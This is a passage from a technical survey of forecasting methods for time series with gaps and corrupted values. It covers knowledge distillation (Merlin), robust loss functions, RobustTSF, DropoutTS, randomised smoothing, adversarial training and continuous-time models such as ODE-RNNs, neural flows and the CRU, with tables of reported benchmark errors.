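*Merlin* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) is a method for training existing forecasters to handle rates of missing data that vary over time. It requires complete historical data.

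A teacher network first learns to forecast from complete windows. A student network of the same design receives the same windows with 25%, 50%, 75% and 90% of the values replaced by zeros. Training penalises the student's forecast error and any differences between its forecasts and internal vectors and those of the teacher. A contrastive loss also pulls together the student's vectors for the same window at different missing rates and pushes apart those for different windows. The extra penalties shrink as training proceeds, so the forecast error dominates at the end. Forecasting requires only the student.

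To test this, the researchers divided the test period into segments with different missing rates. The table shows the MAE of STID, a simple network that also receives the sensor's identity, the time of day and the day of the week. GATGPT is an imputer based on a pretrained language model.

| Training | METR-LA | PEMS04 (road traffic) |
|---|---|---|
| Complete data only | 4.06 | 31.27 |
| One model, all four rates | 3.73 | 25.64 |
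| A model for each rate | 3.61 | 24.52 |
| One model, GATGPT filling | 3.55 | 24.03 |
| A model for each rate, GATGPT filling | 3.48 | 22.15 |
| One model, Merlin | 3.41 | 21.18 |

On PEMS04, including gaps in the training data cut the error by 18%, and Merlin cut it by a further 17%. Without Merlin or imputation, a single model did 5% worse than separate ones, which fits the earlier argument that fixed weights suit only one missing rate. However, STID's equations contain no mask input, and adding one might provide part of Merlin's benefit with less computation. The paper doesn't test this.

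### Forecasting whether a reading will arrive

For each future step, Hu and colleagues' Timeflies forecasts both a value and the probability that the system will record a measurement. An operator could use that probability to plan maintenance or to judge whether a measurement will be available to check the forecast.

One part of the network processes the values and another processes the mask and the timing of gaps. A reliability score for each patch, based on how much of it is present, controls how strongly the gap pattern influences attention between values. The final forecast is

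value forecast = value part + p × gap part

where p is the predicted probability of a reading. Training combines a masked MSE for the values with a classification loss for the future mask.

Hu and colleagues measured the gap forecasts by AUC, the chance that the model gives a higher probability to a randomly chosen recorded step than to a missing one. Random guessing scores 0.5. Timeflies averaged 0.81 on series with more than 40% missing, 0.70 on those with 10% to 40%, and 0.59 on those with less than 10%. The best competitor in each group scored 0.74, 0.66 and 0.56.

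Forecasting the gaps did not reliably improve the value forecasts. On series with more than 40% of values missing, Timeflies had an MAE of 0.303 with the gap forecast and 0.294 without it. In a controlled test with periodic blocks of missing values, it predicted the gaps well (AUC 0.93), but its MAE was 0.704, against 0.705 for a network of equal size that ignored the gap pattern. The blocks were unrelated to the values, so knowing when they would occur did not help forecast the values.

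The value-only version of Timeflies had the lowest average errors in the main benchmark. Its largest lead in MAE was 17% over OLinear, on series with 10% to 40% of values missing. Two of the 21 datasets in that group, both from online retail, account for about four-fifths of this lead, which would be about 4% without them. At least 93% of the test values in these two datasets are missing. Most other models' errors on the rest are nearly equal in size, which suggests that those values are almost constant.

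Timeflies also shows the risk of relying on gap patterns. In the earlier test where the missing rate rose after training, the full model did worse than even an ordinary PatchTST that ignored the mask.

### Missing values in foundation models

Foundation models have to accept series with gaps because users apply them to all kinds of data. Neog and colleagues note that TimesFM and the original Chronos both handled missing values one series at a time, TimesFM through an extra mask channel and Chronos through its attention mask.

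Chronos-2 combines several of the techniques above. It normalises the window using the observed values, puts zeros in the gaps and marks every cell as observed or missing. After normalisation, zero is the window's average, so the model effectively receives a window with its gaps filled by the average and flagged as missing.

A model that accepts gaps can still forecast less accurately because of them. In the $t_0$ tests described earlier, the three models' errors rose by 27% to 56% when 75% of values were missing at scattered points. The model also needs missing values to be marked as missing. If a logger writes 0 or −999 during an outage, the user must convert these codes to missing values first, or the model will treat them as measurements.

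### When unfilled inputs work better

Much depends on whether complete training data exist, because they let an imputer learn from true values at the missing rates it will be used on. With such data, filling the gaps with GATGPT instead of leaving them as zeros lowered STID's error on PEMS04 by about 9% at every missing rate. Merlin used the complete data more effectively and lowered the error by a further 3% to 6%.

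Merlin keeps its advantage when the training data has small gaps. With 5% of that data missing, its error on METR-LA rose by only about 1%. But with the same training gaps and another forecaster, DUET, imputation did just as well as Merlin at the lowest missing rate. Yu and colleagues didn't test heavily incomplete training data, which would leave the teacher few complete windows to learn from.

The case for skipping imputation is stronger when the training record has always had gaps, but the evidence comes mainly from the experiments in *Revisiting*, which used a poorly matched imputer. Even in those experiments, filling the gaps helped six of the seven forecasters on METR-LA, the dataset the two papers share.

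Filling the inputs first may help more as the missing rate rises, which is the opposite of what the paper's argument suggests. On PEMS-BAY, filling raised TimeXer's error from 0.097 to 0.146 with 20% missing but lowered it from 0.162 to 0.134 with 70% missing. On METR-LA with 70% missing, filling lowered DLinear's error from 0.506 to 0.388. A forecaster can learn to work around zeros in a few gaps, where a poor imputer only adds errors, but even rough estimates may be better than zeros when most cells are empty.

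The MissTSM results show that filling scattered gaps with a spline and then using a good ordinary forecaster is hard to beat. A model that accepts gaps should have an advantage when a long gap reaches the forecast origin, but the MissTSM tests are weak evidence on this. If their periodic gaps follow the paper's formula with time counted in steps, each cycle lasts at most five steps, so long outages are rare.

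A forecaster can also receive imputed values together with a mask that marks which values were observed. Le Morvan and Varoquaux found that adding the mask usually helped with tabular data. The comparisons of filled and unfilled inputs above don't include this combination, so they may underestimate how much imputation can help.

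## Robust losses and training on corrupted data

Imputation and masking don't help with wrong targets that nobody has flagged. The loss function determines how strongly those targets affect the network's weights during training.

### Squared, absolute and Huber loss

Let e be the forecast minus the target. The gradient is the slope of the loss as the forecast changes, and its size measures how strongly each target influences training. The Huber loss behaves like squared error when the size of e is below a threshold d and like absolute error above it.

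squared loss = e², with gradient 2e

absolute loss = |e|, with gradient 1 if e is positive and −1 if it is negative

Huber loss = e²/2 if |e| ≤ d, otherwise d(|e| − d/2), with gradient e cut off at −d and d

Suppose a model can output only one constant, and its targets are five greenhouse temperatures: 20, 21, 22, 23 and 24 °C. The table shows the constant that minimises each loss when the targets are correct and when the 22 is misrecorded as 58 or 580.

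| Loss | Correct targets | 22 recorded as 58 | 22 recorded as 580 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared | 22 | 29.2 | 133.6 |
| Absolute | 22 | 23 | 23 |
| Huber, d = 2 | 22 | 22.7 | 22.7 |

At a forecast of 22 °C, the squared-loss gradient from the 58 °C target is −72, while the gradients from the four correct targets cancel out. Under absolute loss, the gradient from the 58 °C target has the same magnitude as that from any other target. It still shifts the resulting forecast by 1 °C because it adds one more value above 22 °C.

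The threshold d has to suit the data. Common software sets d to 1, which is one standard deviation in standardised data. Many forecast errors are smaller than that, so the Huber loss acts mostly like squared loss and limits only the influence of large errors.

### Means, medians and skewed data

A network trained with squared loss learns to predict the mean of the possible outcomes for each input window, because the gradients cancel at the mean of the targets. With absolute loss, it learns to predict the median, since the gradients cancel where as many targets lie above the prediction as below it.

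The mean and median are equal if the outcomes are symmetric but can differ greatly if they are skewed. Suppose a shop sells no spare parts on six days out of ten and five on each of the other four. The mean is 2 a day and the median is 0, so a model trained with absolute loss would forecast zero. A shop that followed this forecast would stock nothing, although it sells about 60 parts a month. The forecast of zero would also have a lower MAE than a forecast of 2 (2.0 against 2.4). The forecast that minimizes the Huber loss with d = 1 is 0.67, which lies between the median and the mean.

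A robust loss therefore changes what the model forecasts as well as how faults affect it. It also can't distinguish a false reading of 58 °C from a real flood or surge in demand, so it reduces the influence of all three on training.

### The adaptive robust loss

The computer-vision researcher Jonathan Barron published a loss in 2019 whose shape depends on a number a, with c setting the scale:

loss = (|a − 2|/a) × [((e/c)²/|a − 2| + 1)^(a/2) − 1]

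As a approaches 2, this becomes squared loss (halved and rescaled). At a = 1 it resembles the Huber loss. As a approaches 0, it becomes log((e/c)²/2 + 1), whose gradient shrinks for very large errors. In the greenhouse example with c = 2, this last loss gives 22.1 °C when the false target is 58 °C and 22.0 °C when it is 580 °C, so the more extreme error does less harm.

The network can learn *a* during training. Lowering *a* reduces the loss for every error, so minimising the loss alone would always push *a* down. Barron prevents this by treating the loss as a probability distribution, which adds a penalty for a low *a*. The learned value reflects how often large errors occur. Barron tested the method mostly on image tasks, so those results don't show how much it helps forecasting.

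### When absolute loss is robust

Cheng, Wen and colleagues (2024), in *RobustTSF*, work out which losses still lead to the right forecast when some targets are wrong. In their model, each value is wrong with probability p, in one of three ways:

- **Constant anomaly:** the true value plus a fixed offset.
- **Missing-type anomaly:** a fixed value such as zero, whatever the truth. This is an unflagged gap.
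- **Gaussian anomaly:** the true value plus a large, normally distributed error.

Their first theorem covers constant and missing-type anomalies. Suppose the loss on the true target, ℓ, and the loss on the wrong target always add up to the same number C, whatever the forecast. The expected loss in training is then

(1 − p)ℓ + p(C − ℓ) = (1 − 2p)ℓ + pC

If p is below one half, this is lowest where ℓ is lowest, so the anomalies don't change the best forecast. Absolute loss meets the condition for any forecast between the two targets. With a true value of 22 and a recorded value of 58, the absolute losses add up to 36 for a forecast of 25 (3 + 33) and for a forecast of 40 (18 + 18). The squared losses add up to 1,098 and 648, so squared loss fails the condition.

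The second theorem states that both losses are robust to Gaussian anomalies. These anomalies have a mean and median of zero, so adding them doesn't shift the mean or the median.

Both theorems assume clean inputs and unlimited data. They also assume that anomalies are equally likely for every input. If a sensor overheats at noon on 60% of days, only 2.5% of its hourly readings are wrong, but most of its noon readings are. A model trained with absolute loss will then learn the wrong noon temperature.

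The result for absolute loss also requires the inputs to determine the true target exactly, which they rarely do. If the true targets are normally distributed around the best forecast, large offsets in one direction move the median by 0.14 of their standard deviation when 10% of targets are wrong, and by 0.57 when 30% are. This is why the earlier example with 30% of targets stored as zeros gave 8.9 under absolute loss instead of 10. Absolute loss still limits the shift, whereas under squared loss it grows with the size of the offset.

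Cheng and colleagues tested the theorems with an LSTM, a recurrent network similar to a GRU. The table shows the LSTM's test MSE on road traffic data after training in which the inputs were clean but 20% of the targets were wrong.

| Training loss | No anomalies | Constant | Missing-type | Gaussian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared | 0.112 | 0.124 | 0.191 | 0.131 |
| Absolute | 0.105 | 0.112 | 0.123 | 0.117 |

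Missing-type anomalies raised the error by 71% under squared loss and by 17% under absolute loss. Constant anomalies raised it by 11% and 7%, a much smaller gap. The offset in the constant anomalies was only half a standard deviation of the series, not much more than the network's ordinary errors. In that range, the median moves almost as far as the mean.

### Dropping suspicious training windows

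Wrong values also end up in the training inputs, where their position affects forecast error. Cheng and colleagues tested one-step forecasts after placing anomalies at the start, middle or end of 16-step training inputs and keeping the targets correct. On road traffic, with 20% missing-type anomalies, MAE was 0.204 for the start, 0.205 for the middle and 0.251 for the end, compared with 0.194 for clean training data. On exchange rates, anomalies at the end raised MAE from 0.047 to 0.214. This fits the earlier account of attenuation. For a day-ahead forecast of a series with a strong daily cycle, the reading at the same hour of the previous day could matter as much as the latest readings.

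Their method, RobustTSF, drops training windows that have an anomaly near the end and trains on the rest with absolute loss. It first fits a trend s to the recorded series z by minimising

Σ |zₜ − sₜ| + λ Σ |sₜ₋₁ − 2sₜ + sₜ₊₁|

The first sum keeps the trend close to the data, and the second penalises bends. With the default λ = 0.3, following a single spike of height h on an otherwise straight stretch adds 1.2h to the objective, while ignoring it adds h, so the trend stays straight. The method then measures how far the readings near the end of each window lie from the trend. By default, it uses a single reading and drops the window if that reading is 0.3 standard deviations or more from the trend.

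The table gives the MAE on clean road-traffic test data after training on data in which 30% of the values, across both inputs and targets, were wrong. The third method trains a forecaster, replaces readings that are far from its predictions, and retrains.

| Training method | No anomalies | Constant | Missing-type | Gaussian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared loss | 0.196 | 0.233 | 0.446 | 0.292 |
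| Absolute loss | 0.194 | 0.231 | 0.295 | 0.233 |
| Replace and retrain | 0.189 | 0.222 | 0.280 | 0.218 |
| RobustTSF | 0.185 | 0.203 | 0.243 | 0.202 |

For missing-type anomalies, changing the loss cut the error by 34%, and dropping windows cut it by a further 18%. For constant anomalies, nearly all of the gain came from dropping windows. Which windows RobustTSF keeps also matters. On electricity data with 30% missing-type anomalies, its MAE was 0.194, compared with 0.211 when it kept a random 70% of windows. Training took about a third longer than usual, but much less time than replacing readings and retraining.

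These errors come from the training round with the lowest test error, which understates every method's error, but RobustTSF also had the lowest error after the final round. Its advantage over plain absolute loss was smaller for longer forecasts. On electricity data with 20% anomalies, its error was 3% to 6% lower for eight-step forecasts.

Faults that last several steps are harder to catch. The penalty for following two neighbouring spikes of equal height is still 1.2h, but the penalty for ignoring them is 2h, so the trend follows them and the window looks clean. In a test on electricity data, RobustTSF beat absolute loss by 11% when an anomaly had a 10% chance of continuing to the next step, and by 4% when the chance was 90%. The rule also drops windows that end in a real surge, so the network is rarely trained to forecast what follows one.

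### Dropout matched to the noise

DropoutTS, the method of Zhong and colleagues, keeps every window but, as mentioned earlier, switches off more of the network's units for the noisier ones. This technique, called dropout, makes it harder for the network to memorise individual examples. DropoutTS sets the dropout rate for each window in five steps:

1. Subtract a straight-line trend and use a Fourier transform to find the strength of each frequency.
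2. Compute the spectral flatness, which is the geometric mean of the strengths divided by their ordinary mean. It is 1 if all frequencies are equally strong, as in ideal white noise, and 0.42 for strengths of 16, 1, 1 and 1.
3. Use the flatness to set a threshold, through a formula with learned weights, and weaken all frequencies below it.
4. Convert the result back into a series. The noise score is the average absolute difference from the original window.
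5. Rescale the scores in each training batch to run from 0 to 1, then convert them to dropout rates between 5% and 50%.

At the recommended starting setting, the cleanest window in a batch gets a dropout rate of 5%, a window with a score of 0.5 gets 31%, and the noisiest gets 44%. Because the scale is relative, some windows get heavy dropout even in a clean dataset.

The table shows the average reduction in MSE on synthetic data with added noise, scored against the clean signal, and on seven real datasets. Informer and Crossformer are Transformers from 2021 and 2023.

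| Model | Synthetic data | Real data |
|---|---|---|
| Informer | 46.0% | 34.2% |
| Crossformer | 11.4% | 7.3% |
| TimesNet | 3.6% | 4.5% |
| PatchTST | 2.8% | 2.1% |
| iTransformer | 1.0% | 1.1% |
| TimeMixer | 0.7% | 2.4% |

The large gains from DropoutTS are for models that performed badly without it. TimeMixer's 2.4% gain comes mostly from the weather data, where its error without DropoutTS was unusually high. Its average gain on the other six datasets is 0.5%.

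The gains also don't grow with the noise. Informer improved by 47% at the lowest noise level and 44% at the highest, and PatchTST improved by 2.4% and 2.0%. This suggests that much of the benefit comes from stronger dropout in general. The paper's component test compares DropoutTS with a fixed dropout rate of 10%, but DropoutTS itself averaged 33% and 27% on the two datasets where the paper reports its rates. A fixed rate of about 30% would be a fairer comparison.

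DropoutTS, however, adds only four learned parameters to a model. Each training step took longer, but Informer needed fewer rounds and trained 31% faster overall. In one test with Informer on weekly influenza data, DropoutTS lowered MSE by 9%. Selective Learning, which leaves unreliable time steps out of the loss, lowered it by 20% but took more than twice as long to train. Using both lowered it by 21%.

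The main risk is that the method treats real fast variation as noise. A single sharp pulse contains all frequencies in nearly equal strength, so a window with a real surge in demand can get the same high score as a noisy one. The method can also miss corrupted data, because slow drift resembles a real trend and a completely stuck sensor produces a flat line with a noise score of zero.

Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that the method fails when a signal spreads over many frequencies, but they go too far in arguing that such series are unpredictable anyway. The earlier series in which each value is 0.9 times the previous one plus a shock has a broad spectrum, yet the latest reading explains 81% of the next value's variance.

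### Protection against corrupted inputs

A loss function acts on errors in the targets during training, but it doesn't repair corrupted inputs once the forecaster is in use. Neither does DropoutTS, which is turned off after training. Cheng and colleagues tested forecasters on electricity data with missing-type anomalies added to the test inputs. A network trained with absolute loss had an MAE of 0.201 when 1% of values were wrong and 0.313 when 5% were. RobustTSF did only slightly better, at 0.183 and 0.302, even though in this test it also replaced the latest reading with the trend value if that reading looked suspicious.

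Other methods prepare the forecaster for bad inputs. The table lists what each one minimises and what it costs.

| Method | What it minimises | Cost in training | Cost in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise or fault augmentation | average loss over simulated faults | corrupting each window | none |
| Randomised training | average loss with random noise added to the data | adding noise to each window | none |
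| Randomised smoothing | nothing new | none | one pass per noisy copy of the window |
| Adversarial training | loss under the worst small change to the input | about four times as much with three search steps | none |
| Ensemble of M networks | the ordinary loss, M times | M times as much | M times as much |

None of them is a general solution. Windmann and colleagues found no training method that improved robustness consistently across models and datasets.

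Augmentation deliberately corrupts the training inputs with noise, spikes, drift or outages but leaves the targets unchanged, which is an advantage over training on a record that is already faulty. In the earlier example, drift affected both inputs and targets, and the forecast error was 0.39. If the same drift affects only the inputs, the learned coefficient falls from 0.9 to 0.72 and the error falls to 0.35. However, the designer must guess which faults will occur, and the network becomes somewhat less accurate on clean inputs.

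### Randomised training and smoothing

Yoon, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Probabilistic Time Series Forecasting*, tested random noise in both training and forecasting with DeepAR, a recurrent network that samples many possible futures. For randomised training, they multiplied every training value, including the targets, by a random factor with a standard deviation of 10%.

Randomised smoothing is applied to a trained forecaster. It makes many copies of the input window, adds fresh noise to each, samples one forecast from each and combines the results. For a linear forecaster, the noise averages out and the mean forecast stays the same. Smoothing therefore helps only where a non-linear network's output changes sharply in response to small changes in the input.

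Smoothing also provides a mathematical guarantee that if an input changes by a total distance r (the square root of the summed squared changes), the quantiles of the forecast distribution move by at most K × r on average. For small changes and a normally distributed one-step forecast, K is the standard deviation of the smoothed forecast divided by that of the added noise. More noise can therefore strengthen the guarantee, but it also makes the forecast less precise. The guarantee covers only stability, so a model that always forecasts the same value would satisfy it perfectly even if that value were inaccurate.

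The researchers then searched for the most harmful input changes of a given size. A size of 1.0 allows a 9% change to every value in the 120-day window or a 100% change to one value. The table shows the error of next-day exchange-rate forecasts, calculated as the total absolute error divided by the sum of the true values.

| Method | No attack | Size 0.4 | Size 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.008 | 0.108 | 0.284 |
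| Smoothing only | 0.015 | 0.090 | 0.260 |
| Randomised training | 0.013 | 0.045 | 0.133 |
| Both | 0.014 | 0.043 | 0.124 |

Randomised training more than halved the error under attack, while smoothing alone reduced it by 8% to 17%. Both methods raised the next-day error on clean data. But over the full forecast horizon, randomised training slightly lowered the error on clean exchange-rate, traffic and electricity data, which surprised Yoon and colleagues. The noise may have reduced overfitting.

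### Adversarial training

Adversarial training looks for the most harmful small change to each training window and then trains the network on the changed window. A common search method, projected gradient descent (PGD), moves every input value a small step in the direction that increases the loss, caps the total change to each value at r, and repeats. Each step needs an extra forward and backward pass through the network, so training takes much more computation.

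If each input to a linear forecaster with weights wᵢ can change by up to r, the worst change moves the forecast by r × Σ|wᵢ|, whereas random noise adds an expected squared error proportional to Σwᵢ². Repeating the latest value and averaging the last 24 readings both have Σ|wᵢ| = 1, so averaging removes most random noise but gives no protection against the worst change, which is a constant offset across the window. Adversarial training therefore prepares a network for small offsets that averaging can't remove, but training on changes of up to 0.1 standard deviations doesn't prepare it for a spike of five standard deviations.

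An attack can also change the forecast for one series by altering the past values of a few others, as Liu, Park and colleagues (2022) showed in *Robust Multivariate Time-Series Forecasting*. Their attack computes a change for every series, then alters only those with the largest total change and leaves the target's own history untouched. As a defence, they train the forecaster together with a second network that learns to generate such attacks. They report that this and a multivariate form of smoothing work better than baseline defences. A faulty sensor can affect its neighbours' forecasts in the same way, though real faults are rarely as harmful as the worst possible one.

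*IdealTSF* (Wang, Lu and Zhang, 2025) combines augmentation with adversarial training. It pretrains an attention model on data with added jumps, noise and runs of zeros, then trains it on the original series alongside a smoothed copy. The evidence for this combination is weak. The paper states that IdealTSF ranks in the top two on every dataset, but in the paper's own results the model has the highest MSE of eight on ETTm1, a 15-minute transformer dataset. The averages for a rival model, Twinsformer, are the same in the traffic test with supposedly noisy inputs as in the noise-free test. Part of the evidence for IdealTSF's new optimiser comes from image classification, not forecasting.

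### Ensembles

An ensemble trains several networks from different random starting weights or on different samples of the data, then averages their forecasts. If each of M networks has error variance v and any two have errors with correlation ρ, the average has error variance

v × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/M)

If the errors of five networks have equal variance and a pairwise correlation of 0.9, averaging the forecasts lowers the error variance by only 8% compared with one network. A corrupted input tends to raise the correlation because every network receives the same wrong value. If five linear networks all give the latest reading a weight of 0.9, a spike of five standard deviations in that reading shifts each forecast, and therefore their average, by 4.5 standard deviations.

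Giving the networks different inputs works better against sensor faults. If five networks each use a different sensor and one sensor fails, the median of their forecasts stays within the range of the other four. However, each network has less information, so its forecasts may be less accurate when all the sensors work.

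## Models that take the observation times as input

Most of the remedies so far change how a model handles values rather than times. Other models take the time of each reading as input, and many of them can forecast for any requested time, not just the next steps on a grid.

### Encoding a time as a vector

Attention ignores the order of its inputs, so a Transformer adds a code for each input's position. Xu, Ruan and colleagues point out in *Self-attention with Functional Time Representation Learning* that this code captures the order of events but not the time between them.

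The simplest alternative is to add the time as one more input number, but Kazemi, Goel and colleagues (2019) argue in *Time2Vec* that recurrent networks often fail to make good use of it. Their encoding turns a time τ into k + 1 numbers:

component 0 = ω₀τ + φ₀

component i = sin(ωᵢτ + φᵢ), for i = 1 to k

The network learns every ω and φ during training. The linear component grows steadily with time, while each sine repeats after 2π/ωᵢ. The table shows the encodings of two gaps from the greenhouse record, 1.2 and 2.8 hours, and of a 26.8-hour gap, which is one day longer than the second. The encodings use ω₀ = 0.1, sines with periods of 24 and 4 hours, and φ = 0 throughout.

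| Gap | Linear | 24-hour sine | 4-hour sine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 h | 0.12 | 0.31 | 0.95 |
| 2.8 h | 0.28 | 0.67 | −0.95 |
| 26.8 h | 2.68 | 0.67 | −0.95 |

The 4-hour sine clearly separates the two short gaps. Neither sine separates 2.8 hours from 26.8 hours, so the network needs the linear component to tell them apart. The matching sine values are useful in a series with a daily cycle, where readings a day apart should look similar.

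The input τ can be the time since the last reading, which shows how old the information is, or the absolute time, which gives the hour of the day, and a forecaster often needs both.

Kazemi and colleagues trained a small network to pick out the multiples of 7 among the numbers 1 to 365. In many runs, the network learned a frequency of about 0.898, which is 2π/7, for one of its main sines, and it classified the unseen last quarter of the numbers perfectly. With a non-periodic function in place of the sine, it always chose the majority class. Their tests on real data cover classification and recommendation, so they don't show how much the encoding helps to forecast measured values.

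The unit of time can matter a lot in practice, although in theory the network can compensate by learning a smaller ω for seconds than for hours. *CORE-BEHRT* (2024), which applies Time2Vec to health records, reports unstable training until the researchers rescaled a year from 8,760 hours to about 1 and limited the size of the linear component. A forecaster that uses absolute time faces a related problem after training, because the linear component keeps growing beyond the range in the training data.

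### Attention over time

Shukla and Marlin (2021), in *Multi-Time Attention Networks for Irregularly Sampled Time Series*, use such encodings to place uneven readings on a regular set of reference points. Their model, mTAN, computes a weighted average of a channel's readings at each reference point r:

weight of reading i = exp(score(r, tᵢ)) / Σⱼ exp(score(r, tⱼ))

estimate at r = Σᵢ weightᵢ × xᵢ

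The score is a learned product of the encodings of r and tᵢ. Suppose the encoding contains a sine and a cosine with a 24-hour period, and the network has learned the score 4 cos(2π(r − tᵢ)/24). For a reference point at noon, three readings would get these weights:

| Reading | Score | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Noon yesterday | 4.00 | 0.63 |
| 4 a.m. today | −2.00 | 0.002 |
| 10 a.m. today | 3.46 | 0.37 |

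To estimate a value at noon, mTAN takes a weighted average of a channel's readings, in which yesterday's noon reading can count for more than the one from two hours ago. Linear interpolation can't do this because it uses only the nearest readings. The full model combines several such averages from all channels and passes them to a recurrent network. Each average uses only actual readings, so mTAN needs no separate imputation step.

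One weakness of the averaging is that the weights always add up to 1, so a channel's only reading gets a weight of 1 at every reference point, whether it is ten minutes or 20 hours old. The average also can't go above the highest reading or below the lowest, so later layers have to continue any trend. Periods with many readings can dominate the average, which is the density bias that DNBNet corrects.

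mTAN predicted deaths in intensive care somewhat better when it learned the frequencies of its time encoding than when it used a fixed positional encoding. The AUC was 0.858 rather than 0.845 on PhysioNet, and 0.854 rather than 0.843 on MIMIC-III. Shukla and Marlin tested interpolation and classification, but not forecasting.

### A hidden state that changes between readings

A standard recurrent network keeps its hidden state constant until the next reading arrives. Continuous-time models instead let the state change during the gap. Rubanova, Chen and Duvenaud (2019), in *Latent ODEs for Irregularly-Sampled Time Series*, describe the change with an ordinary differential equation (ODE), dh/dt = f(h), where f is a neural network that gives the state's rate of change. Their ODE-RNN repeats two steps:

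1. A numerical solver starts from the state after the last reading and follows f until the time of the next one.
2. A GRU combines the resulting state with the new reading.

The exponential decay in GRU-D is the special case f(h) = −ch, which can only shrink the state towards zero. A learned f can also produce cycles. For example, if the state has two components that follow dh₁/dt = −ωh₂ and dh₂/dt = ωh₁, with ω = 2π/24 per hour, then (1, 0) becomes (0, 1) after six hours and (−1, 0) after twelve. The state keeps following this daily cycle even if no readings arrive. To forecast, the model evolves the state forward to the requested time.

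The same paper improves the latent ODE, a related model that describes the whole series as one path from a starting state. An ODE-RNN processes the input window backwards to estimate that state, and the solver then calculates the path through the window and the forecast horizon. This suits simulated physics, where the starting position and speed determine all later movement, better than it suits a hospital patient, where the starting state has to account for every later treatment.

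Estimates of how much slower an ODE-RNN is than other recurrent networks vary widely. Rubanova and colleagues report that an ODE-RNN took 60% longer to evaluate than a GRU. In Shukla and Marlin's tests, a training pass took 16.5 minutes with the ODE-RNN, 0.5 minutes with a recurrent network that received the gap lengths, and 0.2 minutes with mTAN. The ODE solver usually handles a batch of series together and has to stop at every reading time in any of them. Rubanova and colleagues expected this to matter little, but Shukla and Marlin attribute part of the slowdown to it.

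Solvers can also fail when an equation is stiff, meaning that it combines very fast and slow changes. Biloš, Sommer and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Flows*, use the example

dx/dt = −1000x + 3000 − 2000e^(−t)

After a brief initial jump, x follows a smooth curve close to 3 − 2e^(−t). Yet the simplest solver becomes unstable if its steps are longer than 0.002, so it needs at least 7,500 steps to reach t = 15. A neural ODE tested on this problem failed to match the solution even with a solver that adjusts its step size.

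*Enhancing Continuous Time Series Modelling with a Latent ODE-LSTM Approach* (2023) proves that latent ODEs with an ODE-RNN encoder have vanishing and exploding gradients during training. Early readings then have either almost no effect on the learned weights or an effect so large that training becomes unstable.

Neural flows avoid the solver by learning the solution instead of the rate of change. A network F(t, h) directly gives the state after a gap of length t. The design has to ensure that F(0, h) = h and that two different states never merge into one. One version is

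F(t, h) = h + φ(t) × g(t, h), with φ(0) = 0

where g is a network with limits on how strongly it can respond to changes in h.

Biloš and colleagues forecast hospital patients' next three measurements from 36 hours of data. Using a flow instead of an ODE in a continuous version of the GRU lowered MSE from 0.507 to 0.499 on MIMIC-III and from 0.379 to 0.364 on MIMIC-IV, and cut the time per training pass by 60%. The main advantage of flows is therefore speed. On synthetic series, flows extrapolated better than neural ODEs, but the researchers concede that none of the models extrapolated well.

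If the rule of change stays the same over time, moving a state forward by two hours and then by three should give the same result as moving it by five. Unlike an accurate solver, a general neural flow doesn't guarantee this.

### Old information against a new reading

After a long gap, a model should rely more on a new reading, because its prediction has become less certain. *Modeling Irregular Time Series with Continuous Recurrent Units* (Schirmer, Eltayeb and colleagues, 2021) applies this idea in the continuous recurrent unit (CRU), a model that uses the Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking a changing quantity from noisy measurements.

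The earlier hourly series, with a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.95 between readings an hour apart, shows how the filter works. Suppose the current estimate is m with an error variance of v, and the next reading comes after Δ hours with a noise variance of 0.25. The filter first moves the estimate forward:

predicted value = 0.95^Δ × m

predicted variance = 0.95^(2Δ) × v + 1 − 0.95^(2Δ)

It then corrects the prediction with the new reading:

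K = predicted variance / (predicted variance + 0.25)

new estimate = predicted value + K × (reading − predicted value)

If v = 0.1 and the gap is one hour, the predicted variance is 0.19 and the reading gets a weight K of 0.43. After a 13-hour gap, the predicted variance is 0.76 and K rises to 0.75. The same formula gives a noisy reading less weight than a precise one.

In the paper's experiments, the CRU applies these steps to a hidden state of 10 to 30 numbers. An encoder network turns each reading into hidden values and estimates how noisy they are. In a test on pendulum images with varying amounts of noise, the CRU gave noisier images less weight. But because the encoder estimates the noise from the current reading alone, a stuck sensor that repeats a plausible value would still look reliable.

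The CRU doesn't need a solver, but its matrix calculations are slow. On the USHCN weather data, the CRU took 122 seconds per training pass, compared with 81 for the ODE-RNN, 61 for a simplified CRU and 3 for a GRU. On PhysioNet, where reading times differ more between series, the CRU took 114 seconds and the ODE-RNN 299.

Schirmer and colleagues also tested how well these models forecast the second half of a series from the first. The table shows the MSE in hundredths.

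| Model | USHCN | PhysioNet |
|---|---|---|
| GRU | 2.071 | 0.880 |
| GRU with gap lengths | 2.081 | 0.870 |
| Latent ODE | 2.034 | 0.725 |
| ODE-RNN | 1.955 | 0.467 |
| mTAN | 2.360 | 0.340 |
| CRU | 1.273 | 0.629 |

The CRU was best on the weather data and mTAN on the hospital data, so neither design was better overall. In the two GRU rows, adding the gap lengths changed the forecast error by about 1% or less, although it cut the GRU's error by 59% when the task was to fill in hidden pendulum images. The time between two images largely determines how far the pendulum has swung. A forecast far beyond the last reading depends more on how the system behaves, which a model can't learn from gap lengths alone.

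### Patches, graphs and sets

Models can also use observation times to group readings into patches. In tPatchGNN, every patch has the same duration rather than the same number of readings. According to *Mixing It Up*, tPatchGNN processes each channel's patches with a Transformer, then exchanges information between channels with a graph neural network. A fixed duration suits some channels better than others. With three-hour patches, a channel with one reading a day has seven empty patches out of eight each day. APN therefore learns the time span of its patches.

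*Mixing It Up* introduces a simpler model, IMTS-Mixer, which summarises each channel in a single vector. One small network encodes each pair of time and value, another gives the encoding a weight, and the channel's vector is the weighted average of these encodings. A channel with no observations gets a learned default vector. A further network turns the requested time into the weights of the final linear layer, so the model can forecast for any time. In the paper's own tests on four datasets, IMTS-Mixer's error was 2% to 6% lower than tPatchGNN's.

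Graph and set models store only the actual readings, which avoids the mostly empty table in the earlier example with 20 channels.

GraFITi represents each channel and each reading time as a node and stores each value on the line that connects them. To forecast a channel, it adds a node for the future time, connects it to the channel, and predicts the value on that line. In the greenhouse record, both sensors reported at 0.0, 2.2 and 6.1 hours, so these three times connect temperature with humidity. If the humidity readings had come a minute later, the two channels would have had no time in common, and GraFITi couldn't have used one to forecast the other. *Mixing It Up* points out this weakness and also notes that requested times are indirectly connected, so the forecast for 8 p.m. can change if the user also asks for 9 p.m.

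ASTGI adapts the connections between readings to the data instead of relying on shared timestamps. SeFT treats the record as an unordered set of readings with no connections between them. It encodes each reading separately and combines the encodings with attention.

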